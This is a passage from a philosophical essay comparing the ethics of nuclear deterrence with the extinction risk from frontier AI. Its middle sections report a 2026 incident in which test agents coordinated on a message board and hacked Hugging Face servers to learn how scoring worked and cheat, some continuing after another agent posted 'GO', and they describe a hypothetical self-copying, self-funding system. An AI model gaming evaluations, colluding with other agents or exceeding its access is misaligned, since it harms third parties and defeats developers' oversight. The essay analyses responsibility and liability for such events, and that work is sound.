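The third route nearly led to war on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Weiner, in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, thinks that another officer would probably have reported an attack to his commander and so started a nuclear war. This isn't certain, since the commander might also have had doubts. If Soviet leaders had retaliated, they would have done so deliberately, because of a false belief. McMahan's argument covers this case because a massacre of civilians would have been wrong even if the American attack had been real.

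It is harder to apply to a pure accident. In 1961 hydrogen bombs fell by accident over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and Weiner says they probably should have detonated. If they had, people would have died without anyone choosing to kill them. A critic could object to the carelessness, or to keeping such weapons at all, but not on the ground that somebody might deliberately use them.

However, supporters of deterrence cannot entirely disclaim responsibility for accidents. The strategist Thomas Schelling described deterrence as "the threat that leaves something to chance". Neither superpower could credibly threaten to deliberately start a war that would destroy it too, but each could credibly warn that a crisis might get out of control. A state that relies on this warning uses the chance that it will lose control, whereas frontier AI developers have no such use for the danger they create.

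### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The tests used AI agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks with little human supervision. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked,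 so that they could cheat.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The company calls the incident a "warning shot" and accepts that its agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed".

So AI systems can do serious harm that nobody ordered, and hundreds can do it together. But nobody died, and the findings do not show that any existing system could cause human extinction or would try to. The METR and Redwood investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI also ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make its models over 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during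 such tests.

To cause extinction, an AI system would have to be able to kill everyone, have a goal that led it to do so, and escape every attempt to stop it. The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that systems may disobey their developers and weaker evidence that people may be slow to notice. OpenAI discovered the attack about a week after it began, and then stopped the tests. We can learn very little from the attack about whether a system could kill everyone. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 0.38% could accept all these findings and keep roughly the same estimate, but could no longer defend it by claiming that AI systems only do what people tell them to.

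### Does McMahan's argument reach the fourth route?

McMahan's second premise has two parts. The first is that it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do. If an AI system kills people against its developer's wishes, the developer has not done anything like ordering a massacre, so this part does not seem to apply.

The second part is about supporting a policy that carries a risk of wrongdoing. This might apply if the system itself can do wrong. To do wrong, it would have to be a moral agent, able to recognize a reason against an act and hold back because of it. Calling a program an "AI agent" does not show that it is a moral agent, because something can act by itself, as a tiger does, without being able to do wrong.

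The evidence from the attack is mixed. In July, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's view that the models had no malicious intent, and suggested that they might not have considered their actions cheating. The later investigation makes that suggestion hard to believe. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized in their recorded reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. Some agents refused, and another paused because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure, then continued after a second agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission.

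In a person, this would look like a weak conscience giving in to pressure from friends. But models learn from human writing, so they can produce the language of conscience whether or not they have one. The refusals are somewhat better evidence of a conscience than the words, because in those cases the agents also behaved differently.

If such a system is a moral agent, McMahan's argument applies to it fairly well. Suppose a general sends soldiers with a record of indiscipline into a village, with orders to harm nobody, and they massacre the inhabitants. He did not authorize the massacre, but he was wrong to support a policy that carried a risk of wrongdoing. If the system is not a moral agent, its killings are more like the accidental explosion of a bomb, and the argument doesn't apply.

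It would be strange if so much depended on whether a system is a moral agent. Two systems might be equally likely to kill the Nigerian farmer of 2026, one as a moral agent and the other as a mindless program. She has no reason to mind the moral agent more, and the developer seems to have equally strong reasons not to build either system.

One way to avoid this result is to widen the principle, so that it is wrong to risk killing people through what one makes. It would still be about what one does, since it would not require anyone to stop others from building dangerous systems. But it would lose an advantage of McMahan's original version, which does not apply to a careful driver. She might kill somebody by accident, but she runs no appreciable risk of murdering anyone. The wider principle does apply to her and to the cook with the gas stove, so it needs an account of which risks are fair,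 as Lackey's argument did.

A better way is to look for an earlier human decision. It would be wrong to release a system, or to keep running it, when there is good reason to think it might kill everyone. A company that builds such a system puts itself in a position to do this, when it may be under great pressure from investors and competitors. Its executives may sincerely intend to stop if the evidence suggests danger, just as the man with the violent temper may intend to leave his gun in the drawer. McMahan's argument applies to them directly, whether or not the system is a moral agent.

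The strength of this objection depends on how likely companies are to give in to the pressure. OpenAI says that after the attack it paused some of its training and delayed its largest planned run, at significant cost, which suggests that companies can resist. But in late May an internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, and in July the company restarted its tests after agents had caused an outage. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or see its significance. If so, the company failed to pay attention, but its executives did not knowingly go ahead with something they thought too dangerous. The argument also does not cover the case in which a company reasonably but wrongly believes that its system is safe.

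### Product, animal or agent

Courts and legislators now have to decide what a company owes for harm that its systems do without orders. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the incident "entirely foreseeable". No court has yet ruled on the claims (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). A ruling would not settle the moral question, but the law has three familiar models for this kind of harm, and they suggest different moral judgments.

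The first is the maker of a dangerous product. Senator Josh Hawley said of AI agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product," according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. This model is simple if the system is not a moral agent, because the company made something that killed people, as a carmaker might by fitting bad brakes, and nobody else's choice intervened. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Matthew Tokson describes a dispute over how much care excuses the company. Some people favour strict liability, which makes a company pay however careful it was, while others would first ask whether it was negligent.

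If the system is a moral agent, the company has a possible excuse. We don't usually blame a knife maker for a stabbing, because the person with the knife chose to use it. But the company also trained the system that made the choice, and a knife maker who had trained the murderer could not use this excuse.

The second model is the keeper of a dangerous animal. Under the traditional common law, a tiger's keeper is liable if it escapes and mauls a neighbour, however strong the cage was. A dog's keeper is liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that the dog was dangerous. This model suits a system that acts by itself but is not a moral agent, because all the responsibility stays with the keeper.

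It may be unclear whether a new AI system is more like a tiger or a dog, but even a dog's keeper can't claim the danger was unforeseeable once the dog has bitten someone. OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack itself was a much more public warning to every frontier developer. The law professor Ryan Calo told The Straits Times that it should not be hard to prove that a similar incident was foreseeable "now that it's begun to happen".

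If the system is a moral agent, it may deserve some of the blame, and the comparison with an animal is less accurate. That hardly reduces the keeper's blame, though. A prisoner who can plan an escape is to blame for what he does once he is out, but his ability to plan also gives his guards more reason to be careful.

Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, describes a system that would have no keeper to hold responsible. It copies itself to a rented server, pays the rent from funds that only it controls, and leaves no way to trace where it came from. Nobody has documented such a system. Its victims would not know whom to sue, but on the product model, whoever made it would still be responsible.

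The third model is the principal, someone who authorizes another to act on their behalf, as an employer does. OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, according to the law professor Gabriel Weil, but the law currently treats an AI agent very differently. This model is the closest to McMahan's argument, in which citizens authorize leaders who command officers. If the AI system is a moral agent, the company is responsible for what the system does in its assigned work, but can object that the system went beyond its instructions. OpenAI could raise this objection about the attack, since it had instructed the agents to use only one specific weakness in the software they were testing.

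The excuse is weaker if the company knew that it could not supervise its agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing that agents often do too much too quickly for humans to supervise them in detail (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). If the system is not a moral agent, the company has caused the harm itself by using a tool it could not control, because there was nobody else for it to authorize.

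A bill that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced in October 2026 combines the models. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage by hacking, which treats the agent as something that can be reckless. Developers would be liable, much like the owner of a dog that bites, if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to provide reasonable safeguards.

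Under all three models, a developer can be to blame even if nobody gave an order. The models differ on how much care is enough and how much of the blame could fall on the system.

### Several states and several companies

After a nuclear war, soot from American and Soviet weapons would mix in the stratosphere, so the Nigerian farmer of 1985 could not tell whose had ruined his harvest. If either side's attack would have been enough by itself, the fact that he would have starved anyway excuses neither government. If two people separately put a lethal dose of poison in a man's tea, we don't acquit them both. McMahan avoids this problem by objecting to each state's risk of doing wrong, which a state can assess without working out its share of the deaths.

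With AI, the catastrophe is more likely to be caused by a single company's system. Suppose ten companies each impose an independent 0.3% chance of extinction, for a total of about 3%. None of them could fairly call its contribution small, because a 0.3% chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to about 25 million expected deaths. A company whose system did kill everyone would have caused all the deaths, rather than a tenth of them. The other nine might share some responsibility if they had published the methods it used or had pressed it to hurry.

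OpenAI's spokesman said California's lawsuit appears to single out his company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This might be a fair complaint about enforcement, but it does not show that OpenAI acted well. Whether a company may build a system because its rivals would build it anyway is a separate question.

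Companies can also blame their contractors. After one of Meta's models hacked another company during a test, Meta said the model had gained internet access through a mistake by Irregular, an outside firm running the test. In The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, a legal expert compares such cases to a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product and the shop then claiming against the manufacturer. A court can divide the damages between the two firms, but moral responsibility does not have to add up to 100%. If both firms were careless, each may be fully to blame.

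### Citizens, employees, investors and users

McMahan addressed his argument to citizens. No politician could run for office on a promise to bluff, so voters who support deterrence authorize their leaders to intend to retaliate, and to retaliate if deterrence fails. The Leningrad civilian could not vote her government out and did not authorize its policy, so this part of the argument does not apply to her.

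The philosopher Stanley Benn thought deterrence needed public support so general that it would corrupt the whole society. McMahan replied that the policy requires only a few people willing to use the weapons, while everyone else can give it no thought, as most people do. This makes ordinary citizens less like murderers, but it doesn't clearly make them innocent, since they could have thought about it.

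But they could not have learned much. According to Weiner, even the president and members of Congress do not have full access to nuclear target plans. Voters may have authorized the general policy without authorizing a strike on any particular city.

Citizens have authorized AI less directly than nuclear deterrence, because private companies do most AI development and few voters have had a chance to vote on it. Citizens are responsible mainly for what they ask their governments to permit or forbid.

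Employees contribute much more than citizens do. An engineer at a frontier developer chose the job, can resign, and belongs to a small group whose work the company could not easily replace. In these respects she is more like a missile officer than a voter, though, unlike the officer, she has not been trained to kill on command. Her responsibility depends a good deal on whether her work makes the systems more powerful or easier to control.

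She may also know things the public does not, as the team at OpenAI did in May, which gives her a reason to speak up. State attorneys general have asked OpenAI to protect employees from retaliation if they report unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If the company punishes people for reporting, it becomes more blameworthy and gives other employees a better excuse for staying silent.

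Investors are more like voters, since they help choose the people in charge and rarely see the details. But unlike most citizens, they weren't born into the role, and they expect to profit from the risk. Those who give a company new money to train a larger model contribute more to the risk than those who buy existing shares from someone else. Many people own a small part of an AI company through a pension fund without knowing it.

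Users contribute least, because someone who pays for a chatbot gives the company a little money but does not authorize its experiments. The model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face was one OpenAI used only internally and never meant to release. A business that uses an agent for its own work is in a different position, because it decides what the agent is for and what it can access. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a contract may determine which company pays for a mistake, but it does not weaken the Nigerian farmer's complaint against the provider, because she never signed it.

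## Check who consented and who could object

A surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in fifty if the patient has agreed to it. If he performed it on a sleeping stranger, he would seriously wrong the stranger even if it went well. Similarly, the Nigerian farmer of 2026 would have much less to complain about if she, or somebody entitled to agree for her, had agreed to the risk from AI. Hardly anyone claims that all the people endangered by deterrence or AI have explicitly agreed. Defenders are more likely to say that people have tacitly accepted the risk, that governments have accepted it for them, or that people would accept it if asked.

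### Who agreed

A person gives actual consent to a risk when she says or signs that she accepts it, knows roughly what it is, and is free to refuse. None of the three people did this. No American official asked the Leningrad civilian for permission to aim at her city. The farmer of 1985 could hardly have agreed to the risk of a nuclear winter, which was still a very new idea. The farmer of 2026 may have accepted a chatbot's terms, but those terms do not include consent to a chance of human extinction.

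Tacit consent is consent given through conduct, often by staying silent. If the chair of a meeting proposes moving the next one to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none, everyone present has agreed. Their silence counts because they knew the chair was asking, could easily have spoken and would have lost nothing by it. John Locke thought that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory, or even by travelling on its roads. David Hume replied that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning.

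Both farmers are in much the same position as Hume's passenger. The farmer of 1985 could perhaps have moved somewhere a little safer from famine, but no country is safer from extinction than another. The Leningrad civilian could not even object freely. When an independent peace group formed in Moscow in 1982, Soviet authorities put one of its founders in a psychiatric hospital.

Using AI products does not show that people accept the danger of developing them, though a developer might say it does. The farmer faces the same risk whether or not she uses a chatbot, so we can't infer her attitude to the risk from her use of one. Similarly, someone who lives below a dam can use its electricity without agreeing that the owners may skip inspections.

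A government can also consent for its people, if it really represents them and has agreed to the risk. The Soviet government came close to agreeing when it signed a 1972 treaty and a 1974 protocol that limited each superpower to defending one site against missiles. It chose Moscow, and so in effect promised the Americans to leave Leningrad undefended. But the woman who lived there could never vote that government out. Bass (2020), in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, quotes the philosopher David Luban, who wrote that a government may fit its people "the way the sole of a boot fits a human face", and stresses that many nuclear-armed governments have been cruel to their own citizens.

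Nigeria had military rulers in 1985, but its elected government in 2026 has a better claim to speak for the farmer. In 2023 Nigeria, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm. They did not accept that danger by signing.

### How non-nuclear states objected

Governments without nuclear weapons objected to them long before 1985. In 1961 the UN General Assembly declared, by 55 votes to 20, that any state using nuclear weapons would commit a crime against mankind. One of its reasons was that people with no part in the war would suffer too. The United States, Britain and France voted against.

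The best evidence that other states nonetheless accepted the arsenals is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 members by Bass's count. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, all of which tested a weapon before 1967, and the other members promise never to acquire one. In return, those other members get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Nigeria, the farmer's country, agreed to this bargain when it joined in 1968.

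Nuclear states have argued that non-nuclear states accepted their weapons by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and again by agreeing in 1995 to extend it indefinitely. But those states agreed to tolerate the weapons while disarmament was negotiated, which doesn't amount to permission to keep them for fifty years. The nuclear states answer that the treaty sets no deadline and requires them only to negotiate disarmament, not to achieve it. They can also point to the deep cuts in American and Russian arsenals since the 1980s.

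The members still disagree about whether the nuclear states have kept their side of the bargain. In May 2026 a conference to review the treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The last draft had dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which expired in February, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributes the failure to differing views on disarmament, while Goodman says in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that the conference deadlocked over Iran. Russia's foreign ministry did not consider the lack of a document a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции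 по ДНЯО* (2026).

Non-nuclear states also went to court. At the General Assembly's request, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion in July 1996 on whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is ever lawful. It held that either would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that it could not decide about extreme cases of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. Bass describes the court as sharply divided, because the judges split seven to seven and the president cast the deciding vote. But three of the seven who voted against the ruling did so because they thought the weapons unlawful without exception, so ten of the fourteen judges thought using them was at least generally unlawful.

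Some states had argued that the law of neutrality protects a country from damage that crosses its borders from a distant war. The court agreed that this law applies to nuclear weapons but did not say exactly what the law requires. The judges agreed unanimously that states have a duty to pursue and conclude disarmament negotiations. The United States, Britain and France had urged the court not to answer the question, and no nuclear state gave up deterrence because of the opinion.

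The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In 2014 the Marshall Islands tried to enforce the duty to negotiate disarmament by filing cases against all nine nuclear states, but only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction. In October 2016 the court dismissed those three cases without considering whether anyone had broken the law. It held that a legal dispute exists only if the respondent knew, or must have known, that the other side opposed its conduct, and that the Marshall Islands had not made its opposition clear enough before suing. The president's casting vote decided the British case. The dismissals show how easily a country that others have endangered for decades can fail to get a hearing.

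The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, called the threat or use of nuclear weapons incompatible with respect for the right to life in its General Comment 36, published in 2019. Deterrence depends on a threat, so this comes closer to condemning it than the court did. But the committee can only interpret the treaty, not compel anyone to obey, and the United States has long held that such comments are not binding.

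In 2017 the non-nuclear states also wrote a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 of them endorsed, according to Bass. The United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* explains that members may not develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another state station them on their territory. By the end of November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to ABC Color's *Guterres alerta de aumento de riesgo nuclear* (2026). The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they did not intend ever to join, and credited deterrence with keeping the peace for over seventy years. None of the nine nuclear states planned to attend the first conference to review the treaty, according to Kommersant's *Конференция стран—участниц ДЗЯО пройдет без представителей ядерных держав*.

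The ban binds no state that has nuclear weapons, but it makes tacit consent very hard to claim. Nigeria ratified it in 2020, which is about as formal a refusal as a government can give. NATO members have not joined, and Bass notes that Japan and South Korea still rely on American protection. These governments have accepted deterrence on their citizens' behalf, so a West German in 1985 had a weaker complaint about consent than the Nigerian farmer.

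### Häggström's taxi

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver has at least asked. Writing just before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström points out that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives the release might endanger.

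Häggström accepts that the cases differ. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe, and a useful product can do far more good than a shorter taxi ride. But the possible loss is also far greater, and he concludes that Altman has an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver. A driver who lands the jump has still gambled with his passengers' lives, so the release of GPT-5 that month without a catastrophe does not refute Häggström's argument.

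He finds an earlier case in the first nuclear test, in July 1945. By his account, the physicists thought the explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, but they went ahead without completely ruling it out. The project was secret, so outsiders had no chance to object.

People also disagree about how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction we would tolerate in exchange for continuing to develop AI. He put his own at 2%. Häggström gives no figure but says his is far below the current risk, which he thinks is well above 10%. He also warns against applying this limit to each new model separately. If every release had a 2% chance of causing extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98^35, or about 49%.

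Aaronson's limit is 2%, so he would accept the risk if it were 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, but not if it were 3%, as the specialists estimate. The farmer might refuse the risk at either level, and Aaronson's willingness to take it gives nobody permission to impose it on her.

### What polls can show

Häggström believes that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race towards superintelligence. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, 60% of British adults favoured a ban on AI smarter than humans and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before releasing them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for similar limits, published an American survey that October in which 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development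 with little regulation.

Campaigners paid for both surveys, and many respondents had probably never thought about the question before. In 2025, the Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on AI, asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned. Pew's survey included Nigeria but did not ask about extinction.

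A developer therefore cannot honestly claim that the public has accepted the risk. It is less clear whether people would refuse if they knew more about the dangers and the benefits. Even a perfect poll would not be consent, since answering a question does not authorize anyone to act.

### The duty to protect people who were not asked

A state may owe people protection whether or not they have objected. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI for this reason. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

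1. The right to life obliges states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, as well as not to kill them.
2. This duty covers dangers that private companies create, and harm to people in other countries.
3. When the possible harm is grave and irreversible, a state may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing.
4. AI may cause human extinction, which is grave and irreversible.
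5. So states must regulate its development.

General Comment 36 supports the first premise. The committee holds that a state can violate the right to life by failing to deal with a threat, even if nobody dies. This is a legal counterpart to the claim that a risk can wrong the farmer without harming her. The threat need not be immediate. In a case against Australia, the committee considered danger from rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead.

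The argument needs the second premise because human rights law binds states and, so far, not companies. Druzin and colleagues rely on an opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that a state can be responsible for environmental damage abroad if the activity that caused it took place on the state's territory. They think this clearly extends to AI. But other courts have been less willing to hear foreigners. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a climate case that six young Portuguese people had brought against 32 other countries, because the six were outside those countries' jurisdiction. The United States, where most of the leading developers are, does not let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. So even if the United States owes the Nigerian farmer a duty, she has no obvious place to bring a claim.

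The third premise is the precautionary principle. The committee has endorsed it for environmental harm, and Druzin and colleagues argue for extending it to any large but uncertain threat to life. The extension is reasonable, though no court has yet made it for AI. In cases about police protection, the European court has required a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person, which would be a much harder test to meet. Critics also object that regulation would sacrifice certain benefits to prevent speculative harm. But the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose attack on the principle some of them cite, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

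If the argument succeeds, it establishes a duty to regulate, which licences and inspections might satisfy without a ban. The farmer's complaint would then also be partly against the American government, for letting companies endanger her.

### Would everyone have a veto?

The most common objection to requiring consent is that it would let one person stop anything. If 999,999 people in every million agreed to a new technology, about 8,200 people worldwide would still refuse. Häggström reports a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Giving everyone a veto over projects that affect many people would in effect prohibit all such projects, but without that veto it is wrong to call the arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent is not well suited to large engineering projects.

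Requiring unanimous consent would be too strict even if the rule covered only large, inescapable and irreversible risks, rather than every risky technology, including railways and new drugs. Suppose an asteroid is certain to kill everyone unless we deflect it with a device that itself has a 3% chance of killing everyone. If one person refused to consent, hardly anybody would think that we shouldn't use the device.

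Vetoes also favour whatever will happen if nobody agrees. NPT review conferences can adopt a final document only by unanimous approval, so any member can block one while the nuclear states keep their weapons. A universal veto over AI would have the opposite effect, because a single refusal would stop the developers. The objection defeats a requirement that everyone actually consent, but it doesn't show that nobody's consent matters, and defenders still have to say what could replace universal consent.

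Some appeal to hypothetical consent, which is what people would agree to if someone asked. Doctors rely on it when a patient arrives unconscious because they cannot ask her, but someone could ask the farmer. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin of the deterrence debate) argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In his example, I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday if you had asked. On Tuesday I discover that it is a masterpiece. The fact that I would have agreed on Monday does not oblige me to sell it to you for $100 now.

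What people would accept can still be evidence that a risk is reasonable. The Leningrad civilian might have preferred mutual deterrence to a world in which only America had nuclear weapons, but that is a reason to accept Soviet missiles, not the American ones aimed at her. The farmer of 1985 might have accepted deterrence if it made nuclear war less likely. The farmer of 2026 might accept some risk from AI for better medicine, depending on how much of the benefit reached her. These are judgments about what would be good for each of them. Hypothetical consent doesn't require survivors, so people can still appeal to it when the danger is extinction, but it only restates the argument that the benefits justify the risk.

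Compensation is another substitute for consent. A state that builds a road across a woman's land pays her whether or not she agrees. Nozick was wary of allowing this generally, partly because people who are compensated only enough to leave them no worse off lose the chance to bargain for a share of the gains.

The United States settled the Marshall Islanders' claims over nuclear testing in 1986 with a $150 million fund. A tribunal set up under the settlement later awarded more than $2 billion, most of which remains unpaid. Kazakhstan estimates that Soviet tests exposed over 1.3 million people to fallout. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons requires its members to help victims of testing, but the states that did most of the testing have not joined. Kommersant reports that a new international fund for these victims was due to start at the conference, although it was still unclear who would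 pay into it.

Paying victims afterwards is impossible if the harm is extinction. Druzin and colleagues concede that holding developers to account may seem pointless in that case, though they would prosecute those responsible for smaller disasters. Paying everyone in advance, at the rate used earlier, would cost more than the world produces in a year. A developer could offer people less and pay only those who accepted, but it would still endanger those who refused.

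A fair procedure, by contrast, takes place before the harm, so it can be just as fair when the danger is extinction. At a minimum, it must give the people at risk honest information and a real chance to change the outcome. Häggström asks for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed, and says we currently have none of this.

Elections in the United States would be a large improvement, but Americans are only about 4% of the world's people. Even if they voted overwhelmingly to continue, the rest of the world would have had no say. A worldwide vote would still leave out about two billion children, and parents can normally accept a serious risk on a child's behalf only for that child's own good. A fair vote can help settle which reasonable risks we take together, but it cannot make an outrageous one acceptable. A majority has no right, for example, to have a few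 healthy people killed for their organs.

States without frontier developers can at least speak for their people. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state. Both cover only non-military AI, and neither can bind anyone. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries had joined none of seven other prominent initiatives on governing AI. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI in 2024, but Druzin and colleagues note that it does not specifically address the risk of extinction.

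By 1985, the nuclear states had promised the farmer's government, however vaguely, to negotiate an end to the danger. No treaty contains a comparable promise about AI, so the farmer of 2026 has less assurance in this respect than the farmer of 1985 had.

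## Check the defence and the benefits offered as justification

Many defenders of deterrence argued that a nation could endanger people without their consent because it had no other way to defend itself or prevent something worse. This argument may justify the risk to the Leningrad civilian better than the risk to the Nigerian farmer of 1985, since the farmer didn't live in the state that the Americans wanted to deter.

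### National self-defence

Kavka saw a conflict between two principles that most people find attractive. The National Defense Principle allows a nation to do whatever it reasonably believes is necessary to defend itself. The Threat Principle forbids threatening the lives of large numbers of innocent people. If a nuclear threat is the only way to protect a nation, the principles contradict each other. As *The Moral Status of Nuclear Deterrent Threats* explains, Kavka replaced the absolute form of the Threat Principle with a weaker one that weighs the harm threatened against the expected benefits.

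The National Defense Principle also seems too strong. The philosopher Thomas Donaldson criticized the appeal to self-defence in the April 1985 issue of *Ethics*, and cases involving individuals show why it needs limits. Sinnott-Armstrong (1990) points out in *The Ethics of the Bomb* that I may not kill an attacker if I could stop him just as well by knocking him down. Most people also think I may not kill an innocent bystander to prevent someone else from killing me. If I may not do this for myself, it is not obvious why millions of us may do it together. Kavka replies in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* that people who support deterrence are mostly trying to protect one another and not just themselves, which makes them less selfish but leaves the bystander no better off.

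But even the most just war of defence kills some bystanders. Mack (1985), in *Three Ways to Kill Innocent Bystanders*, warns that if nothing could justify or excuse these killings, a nation would have to renounce even precise strikes on an invader's missiles and troops. Part of his answer is that the person who directly causes a death is not always responsible for it. In a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a commandant will have a group of prisoners shot unless a visitor, Jim, shoots one of them. Mack thinks that if Jim does so, the blame can belong to the commandant, who arranged the situation.

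In the original story, the man Jim shoots would have died anyway. Mack leaves this out of his own cases because it would not help to justify killing Soviet civilians, who would survive if nobody fired at them. He also admits that his account looks more like an excuse for the defender than a justification.

Mack's account is strongest when the Soviet Union attacks and the American response kills a civilian who lives near a Soviet missile base. It might even cover a famine that the response causes in Nigeria, if Soviet leaders had left the Americans no other defence. But before any attack there is no aggressor to blame, and there may never be one if the war starts with a false alarm. Self-defence therefore gives a state some justification for endangering an aggressor's civilians, at least those near military targets, but very little for endangering a neutral country's civilians in peacetime.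 It gives a frontier AI developer no justification for endangering people in pursuit of cures or profits, because nobody is attacking the developer. A government that fears a rival's AI has a better claim to self-defence, though how much better depends on what the rival would do.

### Creating a danger and moving one

People often judge someone who moves a danger less harshly than someone who creates one. In an example Thomson made famous, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a passenger can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think he may turn it. But hardly anyone thinks a man on a bridge may push a heavy stranger in front of the trolley to stop it, although this would also kill one person and save five. Thomson suggested that the passenger does something to the threat, whereas the man on the bridge does something to a person.

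She also thought it mattered how the person on the side track came to be there. Turning the trolley is harder to justify if someone promised him he would be safe there than if he is trespassing. Mack makes a similar point about a mountain resort employee who could save two people by deflecting a boulder onto the spot where the employee told a guest to wait. A neutral country is more like the guest than the trespasser, because governments have long treated staying out of a war as a way to be safe from it.

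Lackey cites Thomson's case in his argument against deterrence. He suspects that people are more sympathetic to deflecting a risk than to creating one partly because they assume that creating one adds more evil to the world. He thinks they are wrong, because if deflection is permissible at all, it should be just as permissible to move a risk from two people to five as from five to two. This is hard to believe in the case of Thomson's passenger, who has no reason to kill five people to save two strangers. It is more plausible when the two are saving themselves. Kavka imagines a man who can escape a likely serious injury from dynamite only by throwing it out of the window, where it might hurt passers-by. Kavka thinks he may throw it, although he would be more virtuous if he stayed and faced the explosion.

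Dworkin's bounce-back shield works like this, because it deflects missiles that somebody else has fired. Ordinary deterrence does not, because American missiles were new weapons, and a two-sided war would put more soot into the stratosphere than a Soviet attack alone. The United States was more like a householder who mines his street to frighten off a bomber. The mines may protect his family, but they expose passers-by to a new danger.

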